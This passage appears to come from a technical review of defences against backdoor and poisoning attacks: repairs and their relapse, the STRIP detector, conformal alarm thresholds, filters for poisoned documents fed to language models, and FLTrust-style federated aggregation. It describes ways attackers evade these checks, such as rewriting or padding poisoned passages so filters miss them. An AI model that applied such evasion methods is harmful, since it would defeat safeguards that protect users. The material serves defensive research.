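Some repairs held. With a larger network, for example, the ASR of a patch attack rose only to 18% after I-BAU. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR of the Blended attack stayed below 1% after ANP. But only the repair with the real trigger was reliable across the attacks.

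### Distance from the backdoored model

Min and colleagues explain the relapse by comparing the parameters of each repaired model with those of the backdoored model it came from. If W₀ contains the backdoored parameters and W₁ the repaired ones, then

(1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

describes a line of blended models, from fully backdoored at t = 0 to fully repaired at t = 1. For the model repaired with the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until more than 80% of the blend came from the backdoored model. For the ordinary repairs, it had typically risen above 20% by the time the two halves were about equal. On this account, an ordinary repair stops soon after the trigger fails, and a few poisoned pictures are enough to push the model back.

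Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, reached a similar diagnosis for plain fine-tuning. When they moved the parameters further in the direction fine-tuning had taken, up to twice the distance, the ASR dropped sharply and performance on clean data barely fell. Their method therefore moves the parameters as far as possible from the backdoored ones while keeping the loss on clean examples below a limit.

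These methods usually measure this distance in only one or a few layers, because moving the whole network far from its starting point could make it memorise the few clean examples and do worse on new ones. They also hold the size of the weights steady, because multiplying them all by ten would produce a large distance without changing the model's answers. Distance in one layer may not be enough, since FST also pushes the last layer away from its old weights, and its backdoors came back.

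### Path-Aware Minimization

The remedy that Min and colleagues propose, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), makes the model practise correct answers from a position nearer to the backdoor. It needs clean pictures and copies of them with a reconstructed trigger, which it gets from BTI-DBF. All keep their correct labels. At each step, the method does the following:

1. Start from the current parameters W and move a distance ρ towards the backdoored parameters W₀.
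2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, on both kinds of pictures.
3. Apply that gradient to W.

In symbols, it minimises the average of

L(f(W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖; x), y)

over those pictures. At the shifted position, the trigger works better than it does at W, so there is still something to correct after an ordinary repair would have stopped.

FT-SAM also computes its gradient at shifted parameters, but it chooses the shift that most increases the loss. To test whether this works as well as PAM's shift, the researchers combined FT-SAM with the same reconstructed triggers. After retuning, the ASR for the four attacks was between 92% and 100%, compared with between 3% and 8% for PAM. This is good evidence that the direction of the shift matters, and it supports the explanation based on distance along the line.

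PAM also worked well in the other tests. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR after retuning was between 3.7% and 5.0% for three kinds of network, and on CIFAR-100 it was 1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average was 7.5%, although the paper gives it as below 4.5% on all three datasets. One attack that uses a different trigger for each picture had an ASR of 14% on Tiny-ImageNet.

The repair also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 94.6% to 92.7% in the setting shown in the table. It fell by three points on CIFAR-100 and by five on Tiny-ImageNet.

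Choosing ρ is also difficult. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the researchers used 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender wouldn't know which attack she faced. For the Blended attack, the ASR after retuning was 33% with ρ at 0.1, 10% at 0.3 and 3% at 0.5. The researchers recommend choosing ρ so that accuracy on the validation set stays above a fixed level, such as 92%. This is practical, and the results changed less at larger values of ρ, but validation accuracy can show only that ρ is too large, not that it is too small. PAM also relies on reconstructed triggers, so it may do worse when triggers are hard to reconstruct.

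### Who could retune a repaired model

A defender might object that the retuning test gives the attacker too much power. In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues similarly assumed that the attacker can't interfere once the user has the model. Min and colleagues accept that attackers usually can't change a deployed model's parameters, but they showed that small changes to triggered pictures could also revive a backdoor without retuning the deployed model. They used a retuned copy of the model to work out those changes.

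The test requires only that somebody, not necessarily the attacker, train the repaired model again on 1,000 pictures, of which up to ten are poisoned. In the truck example, the developer might repair the model and later update it with new photographs from the same suppliers. A customer might also download a repaired model and fine-tune it on pictures from the web. If the attacker could rewrite the parameters freely, it wouldn't matter much whether the old backdoor had left a trace, because he could plant a new one.

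In the CIFAR-10 tests, the ASR of the honest model, which had never been backdoored, was never above about 8% after the same retuning. An attacker who can slip only a few pictures into the next update would probably achieve little against such a model, but could regain nearly full control of one that the defender had repaired with I-BAU or FST.

The right repair therefore depends on whether the defender will train the model again, and on what data. If she won't, or will use only data she has verified, FST looks like the better choice because it has lower ASR and higher accuracy. If she expects to update the model with data she can't fully check, PAM is probably worth the lost accuracy, and retraining from scratch on filtered data may be safer still.

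## Setting an alarm threshold on clean inputs

A defender who isn't sure that a repair has worked can also check inputs as they arrive and hold back suspicious ones. This leaves the model unchanged and needs no training data. She gives each input a suspicion score and uses clean inputs to set the alarm threshold, because she has no triggered inputs to learn from.

### Blending each picture with clean ones

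A good trigger works on any picture, so it should still work when the defender alters the picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) built the *STRIP* detector on this idea. They trained a backdoored model to label any handwritten digit with a white square as a 7. The model's predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with other digits, but were 7 every time when they put the square on the 8 and repeated the same blends.

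STRIP handles each incoming picture as follows:

1. Blend it with N clean pictures from the validation set, one at a time.
2. Run the model on each blend and compute the entropy of its output.
3. Average the N entropies and flag the picture if the average is below the threshold.

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. If yₙᵢ is the probability that it gives class i for blend n, the score is

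H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ.

If the model assigns a blend a 50% probability of being a cat, 25% a dog and 25% a ship, the prediction has an entropy of 1.5 bits. If it assigns a 99.9% probability to truck, the entropy is about 0.01 bits.

This formula measures how confident the model is about each blend, not whether its answers agree. A model that confidently gave a different answer for every blend would also score near zero and set off a false alarm. The method works because the model is usually unsure about a blend of two ordinary pictures.

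The researchers tested STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures for each of five combinations of dataset and trigger, with 100 blends per picture. With the false positive rate set at 1%, STRIP missed no triggered pictures in four of the five tests. In the fifth, it missed 1.85% of the digits with a white square. Ten blends were enough for traffic signs, where the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction.

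STRIP also worked against two attacks that Neural Cleanse has difficulty with. It caught every image that had a faint Hello Kitty cartoon covering it. When a model had ten triggers, one for each class, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any class.

Triggers that work only on certain classes are harder to detect. If the white square affects cats but not ships, blending a cat with a ship may stop it from working. Gao and colleagues accept that STRIP is not effective against such triggers.

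An attacker can also train the model on randomly labelled blends of triggered pictures, so that its predictions for them become uncertain. When the researchers tried this, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 99.95%, and the scores of clean and triggered pictures overlapped. But the clean pictures now scored above 3.0, up from an average of about 1.1. The maximum for ten classes is 3.3, so a defender would probably notice the increase. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a more careful attack, which matches the scores of clean and triggered inputs so that no threshold separates them.

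### A threshold from ranks

STRIP uses clean pictures a second time to set its threshold. Gao and colleagues assume that clean scores follow a normal distribution, estimate its mean and standard deviation, and put the threshold at the chosen percentile. For the digits with a white square, the mean was 0.196 and the standard deviation 0.074, so a 1% limit on false alarms puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at about 0.02. A 0.05% limit makes the threshold negative. The scores are entropies, which can't be negative, so the detector would never flag anything. A normal curve can fit most of the scores well and still be wrong about the rare, extreme ones, which determine the false alarm rate.

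The defender can avoid assuming any particular curve by using only the order of the scores. This approach belongs to a family of methods known as conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose that higher scores are more suspicious (for STRIP, put a minus sign in front of the entropy). The defender has scores for n clean inputs, and another clean input arrives. If the n + 1 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Leaving ties aside, the probability that it is above the k-th smallest of the old scores is

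(n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).

To keep this at or below a limit α, the defender chooses

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 100 clean scores and a 5% limit on false positives, 101 × 0.95 is 95.95, which rounds up to 96. The defender therefore flags any input that scores above the 96th smallest clean score. This gives a false positive rate of 5/101, or just under 5%. Using the 95th smallest would give 6/101, or 5.9%, which is over the limit.

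With 19 clean scores, the defender can limit the false alarm rate to 5% by flagging any input that scores above the largest. With 18, the threshold would still have to be the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so no finite threshold guarantees 5%. By the same reasoning, a 1% limit needs at least 99 clean scores and a 0.1% limit needs at least 999.

### How much the limit promises

The 5% is an average over all the clean sets the defender might have drawn, but she has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that someone with an "unlucky" clean set can get too many false alarms every time they use it. For a continuous score, the actual false positive rate follows a beta distribution across clean sets, which is Beta(5, 96) with 100 clean scores and a 5% limit. About 44% of defenders would then have an actual rate above 5%,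 and about 2% would have one above 10%.

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 clean examples. With a 10% limit on false alarms, that typically keeps the actual rate between 8% and 12%. Stricter limits need more data because they depend on the few most extreme scores. Bates and colleagues note that with a 1% limit and 1,600 clean examples, the actual rate may well exceed 1.5%.

The limit on false alarms is also an average over inputs, so a camera system could meet it even if almost all its false alarms came from photographs taken at night. The defender can set separate thresholds for day and night, but each then needs at least 19 clean examples of its own for a 5% limit.

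All of this requires the clean examples to be exchangeable with the clean inputs the model receives in use. If the defender collected her examples in the morning and the camera runs in the afternoon, the different light may change the scores, and the limit may no longer hold. A similar mismatch can also spoil a repair.

Keeping false alarms within the limit doesn't guarantee that the defender will catch many attacks. If she gave each input a random score, a 5% threshold would flag 5% of clean inputs, as intended, but it would also catch only 5% of triggered ones. The detection rate depends on how well the score separates clean inputs from triggered ones, and she can't measure that without triggered inputs.

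### Distance from clean features

At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, Xian, Wang and colleagues presented *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, which combines a threshold of this kind with a different score. The score measures how far an input's features lie from the average clean features, and it counts a deviation as more serious in directions where clean inputs vary little. If φ contains the input's features and μ the clean average, the score is

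(φ − μ)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ − μ), with M = (1 − β)S + β(tr(S)/d)I.

S is the covariance matrix of the clean features, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The second term of M adds a fraction β of the average variance in every direction. In that term, d is the number of features, tr(S) is the sum of their variances and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. Without the second term, an input that is off by 2 in the first feature scores 1, and one that is off by 2 in the second scores 16. With β at 0.5, the scores are 1.3 and 3.4. This correction matters because a network has many features and the clean set is small, so some directions will seem to have almost no variation by chance. Without the correction, ordinary inputs would look extreme in those directions.

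For the threshold, the researchers choose the score that exceeds a share

1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the clean scores. The square root is a safety margin. It makes the actual false positive rate for this defender's own clean set at most α, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 clean examples, the number they normally used, and δ at 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. For a 5% limit, the threshold therefore has to exceed 99.3% of the clean scores. The theorem can't guarantee any limit below 4.3%, and a 1% limit would take over 18,000 clean examples.

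The defender can get a similar guarantee with far fewer examples. Suppose she has 299 clean scores and flags only inputs that score above all of them. Her actual false-alarm rate exceeds 1% only if none of the 299 came from the most suspicious 1% of clean inputs, which has probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%.

Both calculations assume that the clean examples' scores behave like those of new clean inputs. But Xian and colleagues also use these examples to compute μ and S, which tends to make them look more typical than new ones. Bates and colleagues avoid this by building the score on one half of the clean data and setting the threshold on the other. Xian and colleagues instead choose β so that a statistical test finds no difference in scores between examples used in the calculation and examples left out. This is reasonable, but finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none. In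 their experiments, the measured false positive rates agreed with the chosen limits.

The table gives each score's AUC for telling triggered inputs from clean ones (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Attack | CIFAR-10, STRIP | CIFAR-10, feature distance | Traffic signs, STRIP | Traffic signs, feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Faint pattern over the whole picture (Blended) | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
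| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Clean-label (SIG) | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Trigger for chosen classes only (TacT) | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, STRIP did worse than guessing against warped pictures, perhaps because blending destroys the warp that triggers the backdoor. Its result against the faint pattern is surprising, since Gao and colleagues had caught every picture with a similar trigger. The two teams used different networks and training settings, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

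Feature distance did at least as well as STRIP in every test on these two datasets, but it has weaknesses. The researchers tested it against two attacks that train the model to give triggered inputs features close to those of clean ones. On traffic signs, its AUC was 0.86 against one and 0.82 against the other. They also point out that nobody can prove a detector will catch any particular share of triggered inputs without assuming something about what those inputs look like.

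### Why most alarms may be false

Even with a low false positive rate, most alarms can be false if attacks are rare. Suppose 0.1% of a million inputs carry a trigger, and the detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs. It would raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 1,000 | 950 |
| Clean | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

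Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are real, or about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise this to about 49%, if the detector still caught as many attacks. Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Sending 10,000 extra photographs to a second model may take very little compute, but having a person look at each one would take a lot of work.

The defender can also limit the share of false alarms directly. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls the expected share the false discovery rate. To control it, she first gives each input a p-value:

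p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as suspicious)/(n + 1).

She then collects m inputs and sorts their p-values from smallest to largest. With a target share α, she finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once. Bates and colleagues proved that it still works when all the p-values depend on the same clean set, though again only on average over clean sets.

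Setting a threshold this way takes a lot of clean data when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs carry a trigger, and the defender will accept 10% of alarms being false. With 1,000 clean scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, and the procedure can't flag anything unless at least 100 inputs have a p-value that small. Even if all ten triggered inputs do, typically only about ten clean inputs will too, so it flags nothing. With 9,999 clean scores, ten inputs at the smallest possible p-value are enough, so it could flag the triggered inputs alone.

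### A good ranking with a bad threshold

AUC measures how well a score ranks poisoned inputs above clean ones, regardless of the threshold. Suppose clean documents score below 0.05 and poisoned ones score about 0.9, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 catches every poisoned document. If the attacker rewrites the poisoned documents to score 0.1, the AUC is still 1 because they all still score higher than the clean ones, but the detector now catches none of them.

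*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, October 2026) reports real cases much like this. It examines systems that retrieve documents and give them to a language model along with the user's question. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can influence the answers without touching the training data. The study tested ten filters that control which retrieved documents the model may read, using general, medical, financial and legal collections.

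Three of the filters set their thresholds on clean documents, with mixed results. One measures how improbable the text is under a language model. Its target was to flag 1% of clean documents, and it flagged 0.3%. Another, RAGuard, had a target of at most 10% and flagged 9.8%. The third, DRS, looks for unusual changes in directions where clean documents vary little. Its target was 1%, but it flagged 10.3%, possibly because its threshold was set on the 50 best matches for each question and applied to only the best ten, so the two sets weren't exchangeable.

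DRS had a more extreme problem in an earlier draft of the study, where the filter wrongly flagged 94.5% of clean medical documents. The researchers had fitted it on 199 clean documents, each represented by 384 numbers. With fewer documents than numbers, there are directions in which the fitted documents don't vary, so almost any new document looks strange.

RAGuard shows that a threshold can hold the false positive rate on clean inputs steady while detection gets much worse. A common attack, PoisonedRAG, puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question, the system still retrieved 93% of the passages. On the general collection, the share of poisoned passages that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%, while its false positive rate hardly changed, from 6.5% to 6.1%.

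In that case, the ranking also got worse, with the AUC falling from 0.95 to 0.76. A filter that the researchers trained themselves is the clearest example of a good ranking with a bad threshold. On the medical collection, it caught every poisoned document with no false alarms, partly by learning that poisoned documents were short. When the researchers padded the poisoned documents to normal length with shuffled words, the AUC was still 0.953, but the filter missed 98.6% of them.

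The filter blocked documents whose estimated probability of being poisoned exceeded a fixed level. This level was either 0.5 or a value based on how bad a false positive is relative to a miss, and was not set from clean scores. A threshold set on clean documents to allow 5% false positives would have missed 32% of the padded documents, so it would have prevented much of the damage but not all of it. In a related test with ordinary sentences as padding, resetting the threshold using clean scores cut the miss rate from 98% to 75% and raised the false positive rate by 1.5 percentage points.

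If a threshold set on clean documents is too strict, even a filter that ranks documents well can also miss many poisoned ones. In the test with ordinary sentences, the filter that looks for improbable text had an AUC of 0.98 but missed 36% of the poisoned documents at its own threshold. With a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it would have missed 9%.

These experiments used only 40 test questions per collection, and the researchers had to rebuild several of the published filters themselves. Whether their own filter collapsed also depended on the type of classifier, and a different type trained on the same features caught every padded document. But the general problem is easy to overlook, since 12 of the 21 published evaluations the researchers surveyed did not report a false positive rate at the threshold used.

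Adjusting the threshold helps only if the scores separate poisoned documents from clean ones. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question and also padded the medical documents, their filter's AUC fell to about 0.5, and no threshold could have done better than chance.

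## Judging participants in federated learning by the server's own data

In federated learning, the defender can't filter the training data, because it never leaves the participants' devices. Google has trained the next-word predictions of its Gboard phone keyboard this way, so people's messages can stay on their phones, but any phone can send the server a harmful change to the model. If the server has a few clean examples of its own, it can use them as a reference to compare these changes with.

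### One round of training

A round of federated learning has three steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters w to the clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, arrives at new parameters wᵢ, and sends back the update gᵢ = wᵢ − w.
3. The server combines the updates into a single update g and changes the model's parameters to w + αg, where α is the step size.

The usual way to combine the updates, FedAvg, averages them, giving more weight to clients with more examples. A single malicious client can therefore move the model anywhere by sending a large enough update.

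The server receives only long lists of numbers, so it's hard to tell which clients are honest. If most Gboard users write in English and a few in Welsh, the Welsh speakers' updates will look unusual, but so might an attacker's. Some methods compare the clients with one another, for example by taking the median value for each parameter. These methods generally need most clients to be honest, and an attacker who knows the method can design updates that get past it. *FLTrust* reports an attack designed for Krum, a method that selects the one update closest to its neighbours. The attack raised the trained model's error on handwritten digits from 10% to 90%.

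### How FLTrust scores a client

FLTrust gives the server a small clean dataset, usually of 100 examples, which people can collect and label by hand. Google, for instance, had its own employees type on Gboard. In each round, the server trains a copy of the current model on this set, just as a client would, and obtains its own update g₀. It then scores each client by the cosine similarity between the two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Negative values count as zero:

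sᵢ = max(0, (gᵢ · g₀)/(‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖)).

The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own and takes the average, weighted by score:

g = Σᵢ sᵢ (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ.

Suppose the model has two parameters, the server's update is (2, 0) and there are three clients.

| Client's update | Cosine similarity | Score | Update rescaled to length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | (1.41, 1.41) |
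| (−10, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−2, 0) |
| (3, −4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, −1.6) |

A plain average of the three updates is (−2, −1), which moves the first parameter in the wrong direction because the second client's update is so large. FLTrust gives about (1.32, 0.03).

Without the clipping at zero, the scores in the example would add up to only 0.31, and dividing by this would give an update of about (12.1, 0.1), six times as long as the server's. When the researchers left out the clipping in a test on digits, the error rose from 5% to 28% without any attack and to at least 90% with one. Leaving out the rescaling did little harm under most attacks, but the error rose to 94% when malicious clients multiplied their updates by the number of clients.

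### Clients that partly agree with the server

The client that sent (3, −4) keeps 46% of the total weight because its update partly agrees with the server's. The server's update is zero for the second parameter, so its data doesn't indicate which way that parameter should move. One client's update raises the parameter and another's lowers it, and the two almost cancel out. If the client that sent (3, −4) is malicious, it has cancelled nearly all of an honest client's contribution to the second parameter.

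Ren and colleagues' weighting of single training examples has the same weakness. Its dot product would give the suspicious client three times the honest client's weight (6 against 2). Cosine similarity gives the suspicious client slightly less weight than the honest one, because movement in any direction the server's update doesn't share lowers the score.

The server's clean data can help defend against a backdoor even though it contains no trigger. Learning the trigger moves a client's parameters in directions that the server's update doesn't share, which lowers the client's score. However, an honest client also scores lower if its data contains something that the server's data lacks.

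An attacker can also choose how closely the direction of his update matches the server's. If the angle between the two updates is θ, his score is cos θ, and the part of his rescaled update perpendicular to the server's is proportional to sin θ. With many clients, his score hardly changes the total, so his influence in the perpendicular direction is roughly proportional to cos θ × sin θ. This is greatest at 45 degrees, where his score is about 0.71.

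### The original results

The FLTrust experiments used six datasets, 100 clean examples and, unless stated otherwise, 20% malicious clients. They included four attacks meant to raise the overall error. In one, an adaptive attack, the malicious clients know everything, including the server's update, and work together to push the model in the wrong direction. The table shows each method's error, in percent, under the most damaging of the four attacks.

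| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FedAvg, worst attack | Median, worst attack | FLTrust, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, spread evenly over clients (MNIST-0.1) | 4 | 16 | 13 | 4 |
| Digits, spread unevenly (MNIST-0.5) | 4 | 28 | 90 | 6 |
| Clothing | 10 | 90 | 27 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 90 | 82 | 20 |
| Phone users' activities | 3 | 32 | 13 | 5 |
| Tissue images | 10 | 64 | 47 | 13 |

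FLTrust's error on MNIST-0.1 was still 4% when 60% of the clients were malicious and used the adaptive attack. Methods that rely on an honest majority can't be expected to achieve this. Including the clients was also worth the risk. On MNIST-0.5, FLTrust had an error of 5% without an attack, compared with 21% for a model trained only on the server's 100 examples.

FLTrust also resisted a backdoor attack in which malicious clients enlarged their updates. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 100% with FedAvg and 2% with FLTrust. The adaptive attack aimed only to raise the overall error, so these tests don't measure how well FLTrust resists a backdoor designed to get past it. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

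### What the theorem covers

*FLTrust* also includes a theorem that holds for any number of malicious clients. Let w* be the best possible parameters, n the number of clean examples on the server and d the number of parameters in the model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the model's parameters and w* after t rounds is at most

(1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖w⁰ − w*‖ + 12αΔ/ρ, where Δ = σ √(2/n) √(d log 6 + log(3/δ)).

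Here w⁰ contains the starting parameters and σ reflects how much gradients vary between examples. The number ρ depends on the step size, the data and the shape of the loss. If ρ is between 0 and 2, the first term shrinks towards zero as training continues, but the second remains.

The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least a certain amount and so has a single lowest point. This is true of some simple models but not of neural networks. The theorem also assumes that the server's examples and every client's examples come from the same distribution, so it does not cover the Welsh speakers.

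Even where these assumptions hold, the limit is loose for large models. When d is large, Δ is about 1.9σ√(d/n). With 100 clean examples, Δ is about 1.9σ for a model with 100 parameters and 190σ for one with a million. The server would need a million clean examples to bring the larger model's Δ down to 1.9σ.

The proof also doesn't account for any help from honest clients, because the theorem has to cover the case where every client is malicious. It shows that the error of the combined update is at most three times the error of the server's own update, plus twice the length of the true gradient. A server that ignored its clients would therefore have a tighter limit, so the argument for using FLTrust depends on the experiments.

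### When the server's data is unrepresentative

The original experiments showed that FLTrust needs a reasonably balanced clean set. On CIFAR-10, the error under the adaptive attack was 20% when each class made up 10% of the server's set. It rose to 27% when one class made up 40%, and to 68% when one class made up 60%. When one class made up 80%, the error was 90% even without an attack, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

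In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) repeated this test on records of customers' purchases, which fall into 100 classes. When the share of the server's set from a single class rose from 10% to 70%, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. The server's bias thus reduced accuracy by 12 points, about as much as the researchers' own attack, which with 20% of clients malicious took off a further 8.8 points at the 10% share and 14.8 points at the 70% share.

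They still found FLTrust the most consistent of the defences they tested. In their attack, each malicious client works alone and shifts its update just far enough to look normal. On the same purchase data, the attack reduced accuracy by more than 50 points when several other defences were used. They recommend FLTrust whenever the server can collect a small trusted set.

Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, got worse results with FLTrust on CIFAR-10 than the original paper reports. Starting from code published by one of FLTrust's creators, they measured an accuracy of 0.53 without an attack, compared with 0.82 in the original paper. Under the attack designed for Krum, accuracy fell to 0.32, whereas the original paper reports no drop. They could not explain the difference but suspect that the original experiments used an undisclosed starting model or processed the images in some way.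 On images of digits and clothing, FLTrust withstood the attacks about as well as in the original paper, so the doubt mainly concerns CIFAR-10, the harder task.

Rassou and Gonzalez's remedy is to divide the clients into groups with similar data and give each group its own clean set. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the Krum attack from 0.32 to 0.48 but slightly lowered it when malicious clients used wrong labels. However, each of the ten groups had 100 clean examples, ten times as many in total as FLTrust used, and they did not test FLTrust with 1,000. When they split 100 examples among the ten groups, accuracy on digits without an attack fell from 0.96 to 0.79.

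They also tried photographs from wildlife cameras in a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland. FedAvg did best in all three tests, two of which included an attack. Under one attack, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.43 and the grouped version's from 0.65 to 0.60. The training runs were short, but they suggest that scoring clients against unrepresentative data can be worse than not scoring them at all.

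### A backdoor in federated fine-tuning

A company that has already trained a model on its own data can keep some of that data as a clean set, then use federated learning to adapt the model to its users. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested FLTrust in this situation. They trained a small image network to recognise ten kinds of sketch, kept 1,000 of the training sketches on the server, and had ten clients retrain only the last layer. Malicious clients added a pattern of 32 white pixels to a fifth of their training sketches and labelled those sketches as doughnuts.

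The table shows the results after 50 rounds, in percent.

| Malicious clients | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, FLTrust | Malicious clients' weight, FedAvg | Malicious clients' weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.9 | 1.8 | 34 | 18 |
| 50 | 31.3 | 4.0 | 50 | 27 |
| 100 | 54.7 | 50.2 | 100 | 100 |

When half the clients were malicious, FLTrust roughly halved their weight but reduced the attack success rate to about an eighth. Perifanis and Pavlidis think FLTrust's rescaling of updates explains part of this drop, because it limits the length of the malicious updates. Accuracy on ordinary sketches remained above 97%.

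FLTrust never gave a client a score of zero. When half the clients were malicious, honest clients scored 0.43 on average and malicious ones 0.16. Four-fifths of a malicious client's sketches were clean, so its update pointed partly in the same direction as the server's, like (3, −4) in the example. The backdoor's ASR therefore kept rising slowly, from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds.

The attackers in this study did not try to get past FLTrust. An attacker who knew the server's update could score 0.71 by sending an update at 45 degrees to it. Without that knowledge, a score that high would be much harder to reach, since even honest clients averaged only about 0.4. Keeping the server's examples secret therefore probably gives some protection.

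The study also ran each test only once, and the server's examples came from the same source as the test sketches, which favours FLTrust.

They also found that the number of malicious clients can be a poor guide to how much harm an attack does. In another attack, malicious clients labelled all their circles as doughnuts. With FedAvg, three malicious clients who held 64% of all the circles made the model mislabel 12.6% of circles, while five who held only 21% had no effect. FLTrust reduced the error rate in the three-client attack from 12.6% to 0.8%.

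### Ranking updates by loss

A server can also try out each update and measure what it does to the loss on clean examples. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, proposed this for training spread over many computers, some of which may be faulty or malicious. If V is the average loss on a few clean examples and γ is the step size, an update u gets the score

V(w) − V(w + γu) − λ‖u‖².

Zeno scores each update by how much it lowers the loss on the server's examples, minus a penalty for large updates. The server discards the b lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. It picks its examples only after the updates have arrived, so participants can't tailor their updates to them. Unlike RONI, Zeno needs no extra training, because each candidate is already a finished update.

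For a small step, the fall in loss is roughly proportional to the update's dot product with the server's own update. If the two are equal in the earlier example, the falls in loss are 2, −20 and 6, and the updates' squared lengths are 2, 100 and 25. With λ at 0.1, the scores are 1.8, −30 and 3.5, so (3, −4) ranks first. With λ at 0.2, they are 1.6, −40 and 1, so (1, 1) ranks first. If the server discards the lowest-scoring update, it averages the other two and gets (2, −1.5) in both cases. Zeno doesn't shorten the updates it keeps, so (3, −4) has more influence here than under FLTrust.

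On CIFAR-10, with 20 computers and four clean examples per round, Zeno learned about as fast as plain averaging when none were faulty. Xie and colleagues report that it did better than Krum and the median when most of the computers were faulty. Their proof of convergence, unlike FLTrust's, doesn't need a convex loss.

They describe Zeno as needing only one honest participant, but this is less useful than it sounds. The server has to discard at least as many updates as there are faulty computers. To be safe with only one honest computer out of 20, it must discard 19 updates and follow a single one each round. The proof includes an error term that doesn't shrink with further training and is proportional to

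(b − q + 1)(m − q)/(m − b)²,

where q of the m computers are faulty. With 12 faulty computers out of 20, this is 0.125 if the server discards 12 updates and 64 if it discards 19.

Zeno's score has the same weakness as validation accuracy. An update that makes the model respond to a trigger can still lower the clean loss if it also improves the model on ordinary inputs, so it may well rank near the top.

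### Letting clients validate one another

Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) argue in *FLShield* that holding clean data on the server is often impractical and goes against the purpose of federated learning. Mouri and colleagues raise a similar objection, even though they recommend FLTrust. The objection is weaker when the server's examples come from paid volunteers or earlier training, but a server may be unable to collect data as varied as its clients' own.

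FLShield uses the clients' data for validation instead. Sending one client's model to another would be risky, because someone with a model update can sometimes reconstruct the data behind it. The server therefore sends out blends of several clients' updates. In one version, each round works as follows:

1. For each client, the server makes a blend that is 25% that client's update and 75% other clients' updates, weighted by how similar they are to it.
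2. Randomly chosen clients test the blends on their own data. For each class, they report how much a blend lowers the loss compared with the current model.
3. The server discards reports that look like outliers and averages the rest. A blend's score is its result on its worst class.
4. The server keeps the clients whose blends are in the top half, limits the length of their original updates and averages them.

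Reporting each class separately keeps the results comparable between a client with many pictures of cats and one with only a few. Using the worst class helps expose attacks on a single class, which an average over all classes could hide. When Kabir and colleagues used the average instead, accuracy on the attacked class fell from 84% to 73%.

With 40% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, a backdoor attack had a success rate of 66% with FedAvg, 20% with FLTrust and about 2% with FLShield. When the attackers instead relabelled one class as another, the success rates were 42%, 35% and about 6%, respectively. FLTrust did much worse in these tests than in its original ones, perhaps because these attacks leave most of a client's update looking normal.

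The clients testing the blends can catch a backdoor without having any triggered pictures. Triggered pictures take the place of clean ones in each training batch, so a malicious client's update improves the model less on ordinary pictures. When attackers used very few triggered pictures per batch, their blends reached the top half, but with four per batch, the ASR was only 3% even with FedAvg. An attacker who also trained on extra clean pictures might avoid this trade-off.

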